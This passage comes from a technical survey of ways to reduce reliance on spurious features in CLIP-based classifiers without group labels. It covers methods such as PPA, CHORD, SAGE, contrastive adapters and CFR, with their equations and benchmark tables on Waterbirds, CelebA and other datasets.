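With CLIP, a developer can skip the identification model. Zhang and Ré classify the training images zero-shot and treat the misclassified images as a stand-in for minority groups. There is no need to choose when to stop training, and the zero-shot classifier will normally make some errors because it was never fitted to the training labels. Zhang and Ré use these errors to choose pairs of images for training an adapter.

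Their tests of DFR with these flags also covered the ResNet-50 encoder, for which the table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | Living-17 | CIFAR-10.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain linear probe | 7.9 | 11.9 | 53.3 | 51.3 |
| DFR, larger guessed group cut down | 63.9 | 76.9 | 46.7 | 45.0 |
| DFR, smaller guessed group enlarged | 51.3 | 89.6 | 44.0 | 38.5 |

The flags help greatly on Waterbirds and CelebA but hurt performance on the other two datasets, where an ordinary probe already improves on zero-shot classification. Neither of those two datasets has an attribute that makes the wrong class look likely. Zero-shot errors there are probably images that are hard to recognise or that fit their class name poorly, and using those errors to balance the data has no clear benefit.

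Zero-shot errors also reflect correlations in web captions, which can differ from those that the classifier needing correction will learn from the new training set. An attribute that is spurious only in the new data may cause few zero-shot errors. The errors also depend on how the prompts are worded. For the same ResNet-50 encoder, Zhang and Ré report a zero-shot worst-group accuracy of 36.6% on Waterbirds and Zhu and colleagues report 54.2%, a difference that may well come from the prompts.

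### Removing the class names from the features

Zhu and colleagues' method, Project-Probe-Aggregate (PPA), uses CLIP's text encoder to make a classifier more biased. Let $Z$ be the matrix whose $K$ rows are the class embeddings. The projection

$$P = I - Z^{\top}(ZZ^{\top})^{-1}Z$$

removes the part of an image embedding $x$ that lies along the class embeddings. Multiplying out gives $ZP = Z - ZZ^{\top}(ZZ^{\top})^{-1}Z = 0$, so the remainder $Px$ has zero similarity to every class name. Zero-shot classification can't work on it.

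PPA then trains a linear classifier $f_b(x) = W_b P x$ on the remainder, using the ordinary class labels. With $\pi_y$ for the share of class $y$ in the training data, the loss is

$$\ell = -\log \frac{\exp\big(f_b(x)_y + \log \pi_y\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(f_b(x)_{y'} + \log \pi_{y'}\big)}.$$

The added logarithms account for class frequency during training, so the weights $W_b$ don't have to. PPA omits the logarithms at prediction time. Without this correction, the classifier would make extra errors on the rarer class, as JTT's identification model seems to have done with waterbirds on water. Every misclassified training image gets the flag $\hat a = 1$. With two classes, the class labels and flags define four pseudo-groups, on which PPA trains its final classifier.

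Zhu and colleagues support the projection with a result about linear regression, their Proposition 1. Let the rows of $C$ hold the core features of the training examples, let $s$ hold the spurious feature, and let $y$ be the target. The full regression is $y = C\beta + \gamma s + \varepsilon$, where $\gamma$ is the weight on the spurious feature and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Now replace $C$ with the projected features $\tilde C = CP$ and fit again. Three further quantities are needed:

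- $y_o = C(I-P)\beta$ is what the removed features contributed to the full regression.
- $M$ is the matrix that subtracts from any vector its best linear prediction from $\tilde C$.
- $r_s = Ms$ and $r_o = My_o$ are the parts of $s$ and $y_o$ that the remaining core features can't explain.

The new weight on the spurious feature is

$$\gamma' = \gamma + \frac{r_s^{\top} r_o}{r_s^{\top} r_s}.$$

Applying $M$ to the full regression removes the remaining core features, because $M\tilde C = 0$, and leaves $My = r_o + \gamma r_s + M\varepsilon$. Regressing this on $r_s$ gives the formula once the noise averages out. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. If a regression leaves out a useful variable, that variable's weight shifts to whatever correlates with it.

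The denominator is positive unless the remaining core features predict $s$ perfectly. The weight therefore rises exactly when $r_s^{\top} r_o > 0$, that is, when the spurious feature correlates positively with the removed contribution after accounting for the remaining core features. Suppose the bird and the background each take the value $+1$ or $-1$ and agree in 95% of images, and only the bird determines the class. The full regression then has $\gamma = 0$. If the projection removes the bird completely, the new weight is the correlation between bird and background, $\gamma' = 0.95 - 0.05 = 0.9$. If other features still predict the bird exactly, then $r_o = 0$ and the projection does not change the weight.

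CLIP lies somewhere between these cases. On Waterbirds, the projection removes only two of the 1,024 dimensions of a ResNet-50 embedding, and the rest surely hold some information about the bird. The proposition also treats the spurious feature as a separate variable that the projection does not change. In CLIP, the embedding of "waterbird" may point partly towards water, and the projection would then remove some of the background too. So the proposition explains why the projection could work, but experiments are needed to show whether it does on CLIP.

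### How well the flags match the minority group

Zhu and colleagues measured precision and recall on the Waterbirds training set with CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder, counting only the worst group, which they define as the group where an ERM model has the lowest validation accuracy. This group must be the 56 waterbirds on land, because all three recalls correspond to whole numbers of images out of 56, while the first two in the table match no whole number out of the 184 landbirds on water. The image counts in the table are calculated from these figures.

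| Source of the flags | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Waterbirds on land found | Images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot errors | 46.4 | 15.6 | 26 | about 167 |
| JTT | 78.6 | 24.1 | 44 | about 183 |
| Errors after projection | 80.4 | 44.3 | 45 | about 102 |

Zero-shot errors miss more than half of the group. The projection finds just one more waterbird on land than JTT but flags about 80 fewer images, so its advantage is almost entirely in precision.

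The figures don't measure the other minority group, landbirds on water. Zhu and colleagues don't state whether the flagged images include both classes. If they do, at most 57 of the 102 can be landbirds on water, so the biased classifier must have got at least 127 of those 184 landbirds right. A classifier that relied mainly on the background would have misclassified most of them.

A better test is whether the flags improve the final classifier. Zhu and colleagues used the same method to train it with flags from an unprojected classifier, with flags from the projected one, and with the true group labels. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent with the ResNet-50 encoder.

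| Source of the groups | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors without projection | 81.6 | 70.0 | 89.2 |
| Errors after projection | 84.3 | 91.1 | 90.8 |
| True group labels | 86.8 | 91.5 | 91.3 |

The projection makes a large difference on CelebA and a small one on the other two datasets. On all three, results with the inferred groups are within 2.5 points of those with the true groups. However, the approach depends on how well the text encoder represents the classes. Zhu and colleagues expect it to work less well on X-rays, for example, because CLIP may not have learned to represent medical diagnoses.

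### Distance to the class centroid

Other methods look for minority examples in the layout of the embeddings. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, start from the centroid $C_k$ of each class, which is the mean of its embeddings. For an example $x$ of class $y$, they compute

$$d(x) = \lVert x - C_y\rVert^2 - \min_{u\neq y}\lVert x - C_u\rVert^2$$

and assign the example to the minority if $d(x) > 0$, meaning that it lies closer to the centroid of another class than to its own. In effect, the flagged examples are the errors of a classifier that picks the nearest centroid. Such a classifier has no weights to fit to individual images, so it can't memorise them as a network can.

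Their theory shows when this works. Let the class be $y = \pm 1$, and let the embedding be $x = [Ba,\, y,\, \delta]$, where $a = \pm 1$ is the spurious attribute, $B$ is its strength relative to the core feature and $\delta$ is noise. The attribute equals $y$ with probability $\rho > 0.5$. The centroid of class $y$ is then $[(2\rho-1)By,\, y,\, 0]$. The two centroids are mirror images, so $d(x) = -4\,x\cdot C_y$, which equals

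$$-4\big(1 + (2\rho-1)B^2\big)\ \text{ if } a = y, \qquad -4\big(1 - (2\rho-1)B^2\big)\ \text{ if } a = -y.$$

The sign of $d$ separates the groups perfectly if $(2\rho-1)B^2 > 1$. With the 95% correlation of Waterbirds, $B$ must exceed about 1.05, so the spurious feature has to be slightly stronger than the core feature. At a correlation of 75%, it has to be 1.41 times as strong. If the two are equally strong, the method finds nothing at any correlation below 100%. Li and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because a model becomes biased only when the spurious feature is the stronger one. But a weaker attribute can still mislead a classifier when the object in an image is small or partly hidden.

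Their method, Neutralizing Spurious Features (NSF), computes a new centre for each class instead of reweighting the flagged examples directly. This centre is the equally weighted average of the flagged examples' mean and the other examples' mean. In the model above, its spurious part is $(By - By)/2 = 0$, while that of the ordinary centroid is $0.9By$ for $\rho = 0.95$. NSF then learns one scale and one shift per feature, shared by all classes, that bring the examples close to the new centre of their class. This shrinks features that differ between the two subsets. Finally, NSF retrains the classifier on the transformed features.

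### Partitions from several encoders

A spurious attribute that is hard to see in one model's features may stand out in another's. CHORD, which Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, developed from NSF, makes use of this. It corrects a target model with the help of other frozen encoders:

1. Compute the features of the same images with the target model and with several pretrained encoders, including CLIP. A rescaled version of the target's own features can serve as a further source.
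2. In each feature space, split every class by the sign of $d(x)$.
3. Carry each split over to the target's features, and learn a scale and shift as in NSF to remove the difference between the two subsets.
4. Keep a flagged example only if the target's own features also flagged it and if, after the transformation, it lies closest to the centre of its labelled class.
5. Give the examples that pass in more encoders a higher weight, and retrain the last layer on batches drawn half from them and half from the majority.

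The fourth step is to test the proposed split. If the embedding of a landbird image lies near those of waterbirds because of the water in the background, removing the water should move it back toward the other landbirds.

The comparison in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* uses a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet as the target. All figures are worst-group accuracies in per cent.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert |
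|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6 | 47.2 | 31.2 |
| NSF | 91.1 | 84.3 | 70.2 |
| CHORD | 93.1 | 89.1 | 71.4 |

Neither method uses group labels for training or selection here, so the results meet a stricter standard than JTT's. CHORD's Waterbirds figure still benefits from the validation images, which are balanced by background within each class. CHORD uses these images after ERM training to form the splits and retrain the classifier. A developer with an unexamined dataset would not have such balanced images. CelebA is better evidence, since blond men make up only 0.9% of its validation set.

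On CelebA, CHORD averaged 88.6% over three separately trained target networks, against 82.9% when it used only the target's own features. Control experiments suggest that the other encoders contribute useful information. When Li and colleagues replaced all six pretrained encoders' splits with random ones of the same size, accuracy fell from 89.1% to 75.3%. The test in the fourth step helped most when splits were poor. With one random split added to the target's own, accuracy was 77.1% without the test and 83.4% with it. With a split from CLIP added instead, accuracy was 85.9% with or without the test.

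These experiments use CLIP as a source of splits for another model. They don't show how well CHORD would correct CLIP itself.

### Clusters of CLIP embeddings

*SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) divides each class into many small clusters. It embeds the training images with CLIP and applies affinity propagation, an algorithm that chooses some images as exemplars and assigns every other image to one of them. The algorithm starts from the negative squared distance between each pair of embeddings, then alternately updates two scores, one for how well image $k$ would represent image $i$ compared with other candidates, and one for how much support $k$ has from the rest of the images. It doesn't need the number of clusters in advance.

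SAGE fine-tunes the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce images of a given class and cluster. It generates extra training images, mainly for rare clusters, and a small set with equal numbers from each group of similar clusters. This small set replaces the group-balanced data in DFR.

Luo and colleagues checked the clusters afterwards by computing their purity, the share of images whose spurious attribute is the most common one in their cluster. High purity is easy to reach when most images of a class share an attribute, so for comparison the last column gives the purity when each class is treated as a single cluster, calculated from the published group sizes.

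| | Clusters | Purity (%) | Purity with one cluster per class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 180 | 93.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 1,089 | 98.2 | 58.0 |
| MetaShift | 113 | 72.5 | 63.2 |

The clusters separate men and women in CelebA very well. The gain on Waterbirds is smaller than it looks from the 93.7% figure. The match is only weak on MetaShift, which here consists of cats on beds or sofas and dogs with benches or bikes. The MetaShift clusters also hold only about ten images each, and such small clusters have somewhat higher purity by chance.

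With an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 as the classifier, SAGE reached worst-group accuracies of 89.5% on Waterbirds, 85.7% on CelebA and 79.1% on MetaShift, compared with 73.2%, 44.6% and 64.2% for ERM. Most of the gain on Waterbirds and CelebA came from the balanced set. On Waterbirds, the extra training images alone gave 77.5%, while DFR with generated images alone gave between 84.1% and 88.6%, depending on the number of images per cluster. A developer without group labels would have to guess that number. Luo and colleagues also acknowledge that a rare cluster may reflect pose or lighting instead of a spurious attribute.

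### When the flags mean something else

Methods based on errors can't distinguish a mislabelled image from a minority example. If someone labels a landbird on land as a waterbird, a biased classifier will predict "landbird", and the method will flag the image as it would a real waterbird on land. Mislabelling 1% of the Waterbirds training set would affect about 48 images, almost as many as the 56 waterbirds on land. Upweighting the mislabelled images teaches the second model the wrong answer. *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities* (Chen, 2022) found annotation errors in the set that JTT upweights. Removing outliers before reweighting matched or improved on JTT's accuracy. CHORD's test should also filter out some mislabelled images, since removing the background won't move a landbird towards the waterbirds.

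Hard examples cause a similar problem. Zhu and colleagues tested JTT and PPA on Living-17, where the groups are subclasses of nearly equal size. Compared with an ordinary linear probe, JTT lowered worst-group accuracy from 53.3% to 44.0% with ResNet-50 and from 84.0% to 78.7% with ViT-L/14. PPA raised it to 65.0% and 85.0%.

PPA still works well when some flags are wrong. When Zhu and colleagues assigned random flags to a growing share of the training images, its worst-group accuracy stayed high while that share was below 10%. At 10%, about 53 waterbirds on water would wrongly receive the minority flag, roughly doubling the correct set of 56. However, real errors are less evenly spread than random ones. If a classifier systematically misses one kind of minority image, training won't push the final model to improve on that kind.

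Several spurious attributes at once are harder to handle, because a single flag doesn't identify which attribute caused the mistake. Suppose the dogs in a dataset are mostly outdoors and mostly photographed in daylight. A classifier that relies on the outdoor scene will misclassify indoor dogs, which will then be flagged. An outdoor dog photographed at night may not be flagged, so rebalancing by the flags can leave the correlation with daylight in place. CheXpert has six combinations of race and gender in each class, but the flag splits each class into only two groups. SAGE's clusters could in principle separate such combinations, but each of its three benchmarks defines groups by one attribute.

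CHORD has had one direct test of this kind, on CREMA-D, a set of 7,442 recordings in which actors express six emotions. Li and colleagues trained one CHORD model and measured its worst-group accuracy under five groupings by sex, race and age. It beat ERM under all five, averaging 67.0% against 59.6%. The largest gain was for the grouping into four age bands, from 52.6% to 64.5%. GroupDRO models trained with the labels of a single grouping averaged between 55.2% and 60.6%, although Li and colleagues did not tune them. One set of inferred minority examples can therefore help with several attributes without identifying any of them.

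## Contrastive adapters

Guessed groups can be used to rebalance a training set, and also to choose pairs of images that a model should embed alike, such as a waterbird on water and a waterbird on land. Zhang and Ré train an adapter on such pairs and keep CLIP frozen.

### Groups that lie far apart

When zero-shot classification fails on one group of a class, many images of that group lie closer to a wrong class embedding than to the right one. Zhang and Ré suspected that images of the same class but different groups would also lie far from each other. They measured the mean cosine similarity between such images and the alignment loss, which is their mean distance. If $f$ produces the embeddings, and $G$ and $G'$ are the training images of two groups in the same class, the alignment loss is

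$$L_{\text{align}}(G, G') = \frac{1}{|G|\,|G'|}\sum_{x\in G}\sum_{x'\in G'}\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert.$$

Across several CLIP encoders, higher worst-group accuracy went with higher similarity and lower alignment loss. Training an ordinary adapter did not always bring the groups closer together, and on CelebA, where it failed to do so, it also lowered worst-group accuracy.

The loss used in ordinary training helps to explain this. Write $z$ for the output $A(u)$ of the two-layer adapter, scaled to length one, and $w_c$ for the embedding of class $c$. Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy

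$$\ell_{\text{CE}}(u, y) = -\log\frac{e^{z\cdot w_y/\tau}}{\sum_c e^{z\cdot w_c/\tau}}.$$

With two classes, the predicted probabilities depend only on how much more similar $z$ is to one class embedding than to the other. At the temperature of 0.01 that Zhang and Ré use, a difference of 0.05 in cosine similarity gives the correct class a probability of 99.3%. Two waterbird images can both reach that probability while their embeddings remain far apart in every other direction. An adapter can also leave the embeddings of many blond men closer to the wrong class embedding while barely raising the mean loss.

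### Correct-N-Contrast

The idea of training on pairs from different groups comes from Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*. They coloured handwritten digits so that colour predicted the class, and trained ordinary networks on increasingly strong correlations. As the correlation grew, worst-group accuracy fell and the alignment loss rose.

Their method first trains a network by ERM, with enough regularisation to stop it memorising the labels, and records its prediction for every training image. It then trains a second network on sets of images, each containing an anchor, positives from the anchor's class with a different recorded prediction, and negatives from another class with the same one. Suppose the first network predicts "waterbird" whenever it detects water. A waterbird on water then has waterbirds on land as its positives and landbirds on water as its negatives.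 If the second network encodes the background, the anchor becomes less similar to its positives and more similar to its negatives, which raises the loss.

With a fully retrained ResNet-50, this method reached worst-group accuracies of 88.5% on Waterbirds and 88.8% on CelebA, compared with 62.6% and 47.7% for ERM. When Zhang and colleagues chose positives and negatives by class alone, the accuracies fell to 62.3% and 61.5%.

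### How the adapter learns

Zhang and Ré use CLIP's zero-shot predictions in place of the first network's and train only the adapter:

1. Compute the embeddings of all training images and class names, and record the zero-shot prediction for each image.
2. Take as anchor an image that zero-shot classification gets wrong.
3. Draw $P$ positives at random from the images of the same class that it gets right.
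4. Find the images of other classes that are most similar to the anchor, and draw $M$ negatives at random from these neighbours.
5. Update the adapter with a contrastive loss on this set.
6. Update it again with the cross-entropy above, on a batch from a resampled training set. In each class, this set repeats the zero-shot errors until they are as numerous as the correct predictions.

With $z_p$ and $z_m$ for the adapted embeddings of a positive and a negative, the supervised contrastive loss for an anchor is

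$$\ell_{\text{con}} = -\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p}\log\frac{e^{z\cdot z_p/\tau}}{e^{z\cdot z_p/\tau}+\sum_{m}e^{z\cdot z_m/\tau}},$$

where the temperature $\tau$ is now 0.1. Suppose the anchor is a waterbird on land. Its cosine similarity is 0.5 to one positive, a waterbird on water, and 0.7 and 0.3 to two landbirds. The loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{5}}{e^{5}+e^{7}+e^{3}} = -\log\frac{148.4}{1265.1}\approx 2.14.$$

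If training moves the three similarities to 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, the loss falls to

$$-\log\frac{e^{8}}{e^{8}+e^{3}+e^{1}} = -\log\frac{2981.0}{3003.8}\approx 0.008.$$

At the starting position, the gradient for the landbird with similarity 0.7 to the anchor is $e^4 \approx 55$ times that for the landbird with similarity 0.3. Wrong-class images close to the anchor therefore dominate the update, which is why the method draws negatives from the anchor's neighbours.

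On Waterbirds, however, step 4 excludes no candidate negatives. Zhang and Ré draw 2,048 negatives from the 4,096 nearest neighbours, but the training set has only 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds, so every image of the other class is eligible. Any benefit from the sampling on this dataset must come from the anchors, positives and repeated errors.

The cross-entropy term is needed because the contrastive loss compares images only with each other. Rotating all the adapted embeddings together would leave that loss unchanged but alter how they compare with the class embeddings, which determines the prediction. Without cross-entropy, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 82.4% with ViT-L/14 but only 23.1% with ViT-B/32, where it also varied greatly between runs. Images that zero-shot CLIP misclassifies are repeated so that those it already classifies correctly don't dominate the cross-entropy.

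### How Zhang and Ré chose the settings

Zhang and Ré used the group labels of the validation data to choose the stopping point, learning rate, weight decay, and numbers of positives and negatives. They did not tune the contrastive temperature or the size of the adapter's hidden layer.

Zhang and Ré also used validation labels to choose how to guess the groups. As an alternative to zero-shot predictions, they divided the embeddings into as many clusters as there are classes. They first compressed the embeddings with UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together, and then applied K-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of a fixed number of cluster centres. Clustering gave better validation results on Waterbirds and CelebA, so they used it on those datasets for both contrastive adapters and their comparison with DFR. The "zero-shot errors" on these two datasets were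 therefore images whose labels did not match their clusters.

This probably helped, because CLIP's Waterbirds embeddings separate more clearly by background than by bird, so two clusters may roughly separate land from water. It also means that the poor recall and precision Zhu and colleagues measured for true zero-shot errors on Waterbirds may not apply to the guesses behind the published result. A developer without validation group labels could not have told directly which kind of guess was better.

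### Results on nine tests

With the ResNet-50 encoder, contrastive adapters reached worst-group accuracies of 83.7% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA. With ViT-L/14, they reached 86.9% and 84.6%. Average accuracy with ResNet-50 was 89.4% on Waterbirds and 90.7% on CelebA, 6.6 and 3.5 points lower than with an ordinary adapter.

Each adapter has about 1% as many parameters as a ResNet-50, the network that most competing methods retrain. Training on Waterbirds took about 30 minutes on one GPU. Correct-N-Contrast scored higher on Waterbirds, but it retrains the whole network.

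The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent on all nine tests that Zhang and Ré used. The image results are for ResNet-50, and the two text results, CivilComments and Amazon, are for GPT-Neo 1.3B. The task in CivilComments is to classify whether an online comment is toxic. Nonliving-26 is similar to Living-17 but contains images of objects, and CIFAR-10.001 is similar to CIFAR-10.02 but has a different second source.

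| Test | What separates the groups | Zero-shot | Ordinary adapter | Contrastive adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 36.6 | 60.8 | 83.7 |
| CelebA | Gender | 74.0 | 36.1 | 90.0 |
| CivilComments | Identity mentioned | 16.0 | 32.1 | 50.1 |
| Amazon | Product category | 79.4 | 87.2 | 87.9 |
| FMoW | Region of the world | 10.5 | 41.3 | 39.2 |
| Living-17 | Kind of animal | 6.0 | 70.7 | 62.0 |
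| Nonliving-26 | Kind of object | 6.0 | 61.3 | 55.3 |
| CIFAR-10.001 | Source dataset | 31.4 | 68.2 | 59.7 |
| CIFAR-10.02 | Source dataset | 39.1 | 68.8 | 60.7 |

Contrastive adapters improved on zero-shot classification in every test, by between 8.5 points (Amazon) and 56.0 points (Living-17). But zero-shot classification is a weak baseline for a method that trains on labelled data. An ordinary adapter trained on the same data did better than the contrastive adapter on five of the nine tests, including Living-17. The difference on Amazon is smaller than the variation between runs. On CivilComments, the contrastive adapter made the classifier more even across groups, but average accuracy fell from 74.8% zero-shot to 54.2%, which makes the classifier not very useful.

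Contrastive adapters don't always improve on zero-shot classification. In the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, the adapters reached 77.9% worst-group accuracy on MetaShift with ResNet-50, while zero-shot classification reached 86.2%. With ViT-L/14, the figures were 91.3% and 93.2%.

### When an ordinary adapter is better

Contrastive adapters clearly outperform an ordinary adapter only on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, the three tests that Zhang and Ré classify as having a spurious attribute. To find out which part of the method matters, they switched off the contrastive loss and the sampling by guessed errors one at a time. The table shows the resulting worst-group accuracy in per cent with ResNet-50.

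| | Waterbirds | CelebA | Living-17 | CIFAR-10.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 60.8 | 36.1 | 70.7 | 68.8 |
| Sampling by errors only | 56.3 | 84.5 | 58.7 | 58.5 |
| Contrastive loss only | 75.2 | 51.4 | 67.4 | 66.9 |
| Both | 83.7 | 90.0 | 62.0 | 60.7 |

On CelebA, most of the gain comes from the sampling. A linear probe retrained by DFR with the same guessed groups reached 89.6%, almost as high as the full contrastive method. The contrastive loss matters more on Waterbirds, where repeating the guessed errors alone does not help.

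On Living-17 and CIFAR-10.02, the sampling causes most of the harm. Zhang and Ré found that ordinary adapters worked better when the groups were balanced, as they nearly are in Living-17, where each group has between 1,009 and 1,076 images. Random batches already contain similar numbers from every group, so they don't need rebalancing. Repeating the misclassified images instead gives extra weight to hard or unusual ones. Zero-shot classification gets about 87% of the Living-17 test images right. If its accuracy on the training images is similar, each misclassified image counts between six and seven times as much as a correctly classified one.

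The groups in CIFAR-10.02 are unequal in size, but an image's source is a poor predictor of its class. Sampling by errors therefore has no spurious correlation to correct.

A developer who doesn't know the groups can't check in advance which of these cases applies. In settings that don't suit contrastive adapters, even a method without any training can outperform them. When Zhang and Ré gave each Living-17 test image the class of its most similar training image, worst-group accuracy was 64.0%, slightly above the contrastive adapter's 62.0%. The same method reached only 19.4% on CelebA.

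### The alignment bound

Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for bringing groups together. Consider a class $y$ with $k$ groups, where group $g$ has $n_g$ training images. Let $W$ be the weight matrix of the last layer, with norm at most $B$. Let the loss change by at most $C_1$ times any change in the classifier's outputs, and never exceed $C_2$. Their Theorem 3.1 states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

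$$L_{\text{worst}}(y) - L_{\text{avg}}(y) \;\le\; B\,C_1\,L_{\text{align}}(y) \;+\; \max_g\, C_2\sqrt{\frac{8\log(k/\delta)}{n_g}}.$$

The left-hand side is the gap between the class's worst-group loss and its average loss. $L_{\text{align}}(y)$ is the largest alignment loss between any two groups in the class.

The first term comes from comparing two images of the same class. Their outputs differ by at most $B\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert$, so their losses differ by at most $C_1$ times that amount. Averaging over all pairs from two groups bounds the difference between the groups' mean losses. The average loss on the class lies between the losses of its best and worst groups, so the same bound applies to the gap between the worst-group loss and the average loss. The second term accounts for the difference between the training images and the population they come from.

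The bound doesn't guarantee low loss on the worst group, since the average loss can be high. If every image had the same embedding, the alignment loss would be zero but the classifier would be useless. Training therefore also needs the negatives and the cross-entropy term.

Its numerical guarantees are also weak. For the 56 waterbirds on land, with two groups and $\delta = 0.05$, the square root is 0.73, so the bound allows a gap of 73% of the largest possible loss even with perfect alignment. In a contrastive adapter, the last layer consists of the class embeddings divided by the temperature of 0.01, so $B$ is at least 100. For cross-entropy, $C_1$ is $\sqrt{2}$, so the bound allows a gap of at least 14 between groups at a mean distance of 0.1, while guessing evenly between two classes gives a loss of only 0.69.

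Alignment doesn't perfectly predict worst-group accuracy in practice either. In separate Waterbirds experiments, Zhang and colleagues selected negatives only by the first network's prediction or only by class. Selecting by prediction gave better worst-group accuracy (86.1% against 82.2%) but a higher alignment loss (0.667 against 0.622). It also produced embeddings with much less information about the background, which may matter more than the distance between groups.

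### Small networks and small training sets

Zhang and Ré use the bound to argue that adapters should need less data than large networks. They write that the bound scales with the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can stretch the distance between two inputs. They estimate this constant at 29.3 for a trained adapter, far below published estimates for larger networks.

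But the only Lipschitz constant in Theorem 3.1, $C_1$, belongs to the loss. The theorem also has no term for the network's flexibility. A flexible network could memorise its training images, map each class to a single point and still fail on new minority images, so the bound can't hold for every network trained on the images used to measure its alignment. A low Lipschitz constant could help to close this gap, but showing this would take a separate argument. The comparison with larger networks is also uneven, because the adapter takes CLIP embeddings as input, while a ResNet-50 takes pixels.

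The experiments support the practical claim better. Zhang and Ré cut the Waterbirds training set to 100 images, with one in the smallest group, and the contrastive adapter's worst-group accuracy was 20.8 points above zero-shot classification. The adapter also beat Spread Spurious Attribute, which learns to predict groups from a small set of group labels and then trains a full ResNet-50, by 42.6 points with 100 training images and 25.9 points with 250. With 100 images, Spread Spurious Attribute was 17.6 points below zero-shot classification, which would imply a lead of 38.4 points for the adapter instead of 42.6, but the lead is large either way.

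CLIP's pretraining probably accounts for much of this lead, since the ResNet-50 was pretrained only on ImageNet. The full Waterbirds validation set also has about 1,200 images with group labels, so a developer with only 100 images could not choose settings in the same way.

### Adapter methods since 2025

Zhu and colleagues tested whether an adapter is needed. They trained one that transforms both image and class embeddings, using PPA's pseudo-groups and a loss that corrects for the frequency of each pseudo-group, without any contrastive term. The table compares its worst-group accuracy (in per cent, with ResNet-50) with that of a linear classifier trained in the same way.

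| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter, ordinary training | 61.4 | 60.6 | 84.6 |
| Adapter, PPA | 78.2 | 91.5 | 87.7 |
| Linear classifier, PPA | 84.3 | 91.1 | 90.8 |

The linear classifier is clearly better on Waterbirds and MetaShift and almost equal on CelebA. It also has 4,096 parameters, about 1/64 as many as Zhang and Ré's adapter. On these datasets, good guesses about the groups and a correction for their sizes seem to work at least as well as a nonlinear transformation of the embeddings.

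*SpurCon* (Nadir, Levi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the contrastive loss but adds information about the spurious attribute. It is designed for medical images, where an expert may know that tubes or rulers can mislead a classifier. The expert labels a few examples with and without the attribute, spread evenly over the classes. The mean embedding of the examples for each attribute value is a prototype, and every other image gets the attribute label of the most similar prototype. The attribute must therefore be known, but nobody has to label the whole dataset.

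SpurCon then trains a small network on frozen embeddings and sorts the positives for each anchor into three sets. It gives a weight of 4 to images that share the anchor's class and patient but differ in the spurious attribute, 2 to images that share all three, and 1 to images that share only the class. If $\ell_{i,p}$ is the log-probability that the contrastive loss assigns to positive $p$ for anchor $i$, and $P_k(i)$ is the $k$-th set with weight $\alpha_k$, the loss is

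$$L = -\sum_i\sum_{k=1}^{3}\frac{\alpha_k}{|P_k(i)|}\sum_{p\in P_k(i)}\ell_{i,p}.$$

Dividing by the size of each set keeps the many images that share only a class from outweighing the few pairs that differ only in the attribute. Logistic regression on the new embeddings makes the final prediction.

SpurCon reached worst-group accuracies of 87.1% on Waterbirds and 73.0% on a version of CheXpert in which the spurious attribute is the presence of a medical device. With contrastive adapters, Nadir and colleagues obtained 77.7% and 50.8%. Their Waterbirds score is lower than either of the two that Zhang and Ré reported. The methods also used different encoders on CheXpert, where SpurCon used BiomedCLIP, which was trained on biomedical images and text, and the contrastive adapters used ordinary CLIP.

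A simpler baseline used SpurCon's predicted attribute labels to reweight logistic regression on the original embeddings. It scored 79.4% on Waterbirds and 71.0% on CheXpert, compared with 58.1% and 35.6% without the weights. Contrastive training added 7.7 points over this baseline on Waterbirds but only 2.0 on CheXpert. The Waterbirds gain also relied on extra annotation. In place of the patient's identity, Nadir and colleagues used the bird's species, which determines whether it is a waterbird.

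## Recalibrating CLIP's projection head

Contrastive Feature Recalibration (CFR), by You and colleagues, retrains CLIP's existing projection head, whereas an adapter adds new layers after the image encoder. "Recalibration" here means changing where images lie in the embedding space, so that images of the same class lie together whatever their background. It does not mean making predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, which is the usual sense of "calibration" in machine learning.

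Recalibration changes only the projection head's parameters $\theta$ and keeps everything before the head frozen. For an image $x$, let $v$ be the feature that enters the head and $f_\theta(v)$ the embedding that leaves it. In ViT-L/14, the head is a single matrix that turns 1,024 numbers into 768, so it has about 786,000 parameters. In ResNet-50, the head's input is a 7-by-7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position, so the head also has to combine the positions.

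### Choosing which images to correct

In CFR, You et al. first train the projection head on the class labels with ordinary cross-entropy. They then build a calibration set from the training images that this ERM-tuned model misclassifies, and each of these images serves as an anchor in the next step. Like other methods that infer groups from mistakes, CFR assumes that many of these errors come from minority groups.

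The paper describes this step in two ways. You and colleagues write in the introduction that the set contains samples "misclassified by the pre-trained CLIP", which would mean zero-shot errors. The method section and the appendix both use the errors of the ERM-tuned model, and the appendix details the procedure, so they probably ran that version.

Tuning CLIP on skewed data with ERM makes it more biased, so its errors are a better guide to the minority group than those of pretrained CLIP. On CelebA with the vision transformer, pretrained CLIP scored 70.6% on the worst group and 85.0% on average, while the ERM-tuned model scored 23.3% and 94.3%. If accuracy on the training images is similar, the tuned model misclassifies about 9,300 of them, of which about 1,060 (11%) show blond men. Pretrained CLIP would misclassify about 24,000, of which at most 410 (less than 2%) show blond men.

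### Moving the anchors

For each anchor, CFR draws 16 positives, $P(x)$, at random from the images of the same class that the tuned model classifies correctly. It also keeps an estimate of each class's centroid, which it updates with every new set of positives:

$$c_y \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,c_y + \frac{\gamma}{|P(x)|}\sum_{x'\in P(x)} f_\theta(v').$$

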